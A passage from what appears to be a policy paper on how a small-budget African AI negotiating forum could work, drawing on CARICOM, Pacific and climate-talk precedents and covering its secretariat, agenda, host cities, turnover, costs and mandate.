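The joint team influenced the negotiation, but not all governments felt bound by what it agreed. Guyana's president criticised the deal and signed late in 2008, after most of the region, and Haiti signed more than a year after the others. Donors had paid for much of the team's work. In 2009 governments moved the team into the CARICOM secretariat, so the region kept a negotiating office, but it was no longer a separate body with its own leadership.

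Pacific island states shared an office that advised them on a regional trade agreement. Australia and New Zealand funded the office while negotiating against the islands. The advisers may have been independent, but an African AI forum should avoid having Microsoft or Google fund its advisers in the same way.

Online meetings are the cheapest way to include more people. Klöck and colleagues suggest moving some technical climate work online, with help for countries that have poor internet connections. Time zones limit the benefit, since a session in Geneva from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m. in July runs from 8 p.m. to 4 a.m. in Fiji. The UN held three weeks of climate talks online in June 2021, but governments postponed formal decisions until they could meet in person. Online sessions suit briefings and early drafts better than the last hours of a negotiation, when delegates make deals in corridors.

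A permanent secretariat helps mainly by providing continuity. The African Telecommunications Union's office in Nairobi can track a proposal for four years, however often a government replaces its delegate. A secretariat isn't essential for influence, since the island alliance gained it in the climate talks without one. But the islands had unusually committed diplomats and a shared threat, which African governments can't count on having for AI.

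### A forum that small teams could use

An African AI forum could reduce the need for large delegations by holding its negotiating sessions one at a time. Klöck and colleagues make a similar argument for a shorter climate agenda. If the forum discussed only three or four proposals a year, two officials could follow all of them. Such a short agenda would disappoint ministries that want sessions on farming, jobs or start-ups, but the AU already holds conferences on those subjects.

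The choice of host could remove some visa problems. Benin, The Gambia, Ghana, Rwanda and Seychelles let citizens of all African countries enter without a visa, so African delegates would find Kigali or Accra easier to reach than many other capitals. Holding the forum directly before or after a meeting that officials already attend would save a fare. Interpreters should include Portuguese speakers and stay for the drafting, when misunderstandings do the most harm.

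To deal with turnover, each government could name two contacts and promise to replace only one at a time. The secretariat would keep a short file on each country's past positions and any work it had promised. In the Malawian example, the successor could then have read the Chichewa proposal on the way to Bridgetown.

Weak instructions are harder to fix from outside. The secretariat could send ministries a two-page draft three months early and ask them to approve, reject or amend it. It should not count silence as consent, even though doing so would be faster, because a government that never read a position is unlikely to defend it.

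Such a secretariat would cost $850,000 a year if it had five staff at $100,000 each and spent $350,000 on interpretation, translation and travel. Divided equally among 55 AU members, that is only about $15,500 each, roughly the cost of sending one Malawian official to the five meetings. If members paid for the staff and donors paid only for travel and extra projects, the forum could survive the loss of a donor, though fewer people would attend.

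The ten-year mandate that Segun and colleagues propose would help the secretariat recruit people and keep its records, and would let donors fund several years of national preparation, as the second Codex fund does. But it would not keep officials in their posts in Lilongwe or make governments pay their dues, and the Malabo convention took nearly a decade to come into force. A five-year mandate with guaranteed funding, renewed only if governments have used the forum's drafts in real negotiations or laws, would be safer than a ten-year mandate without a budget.
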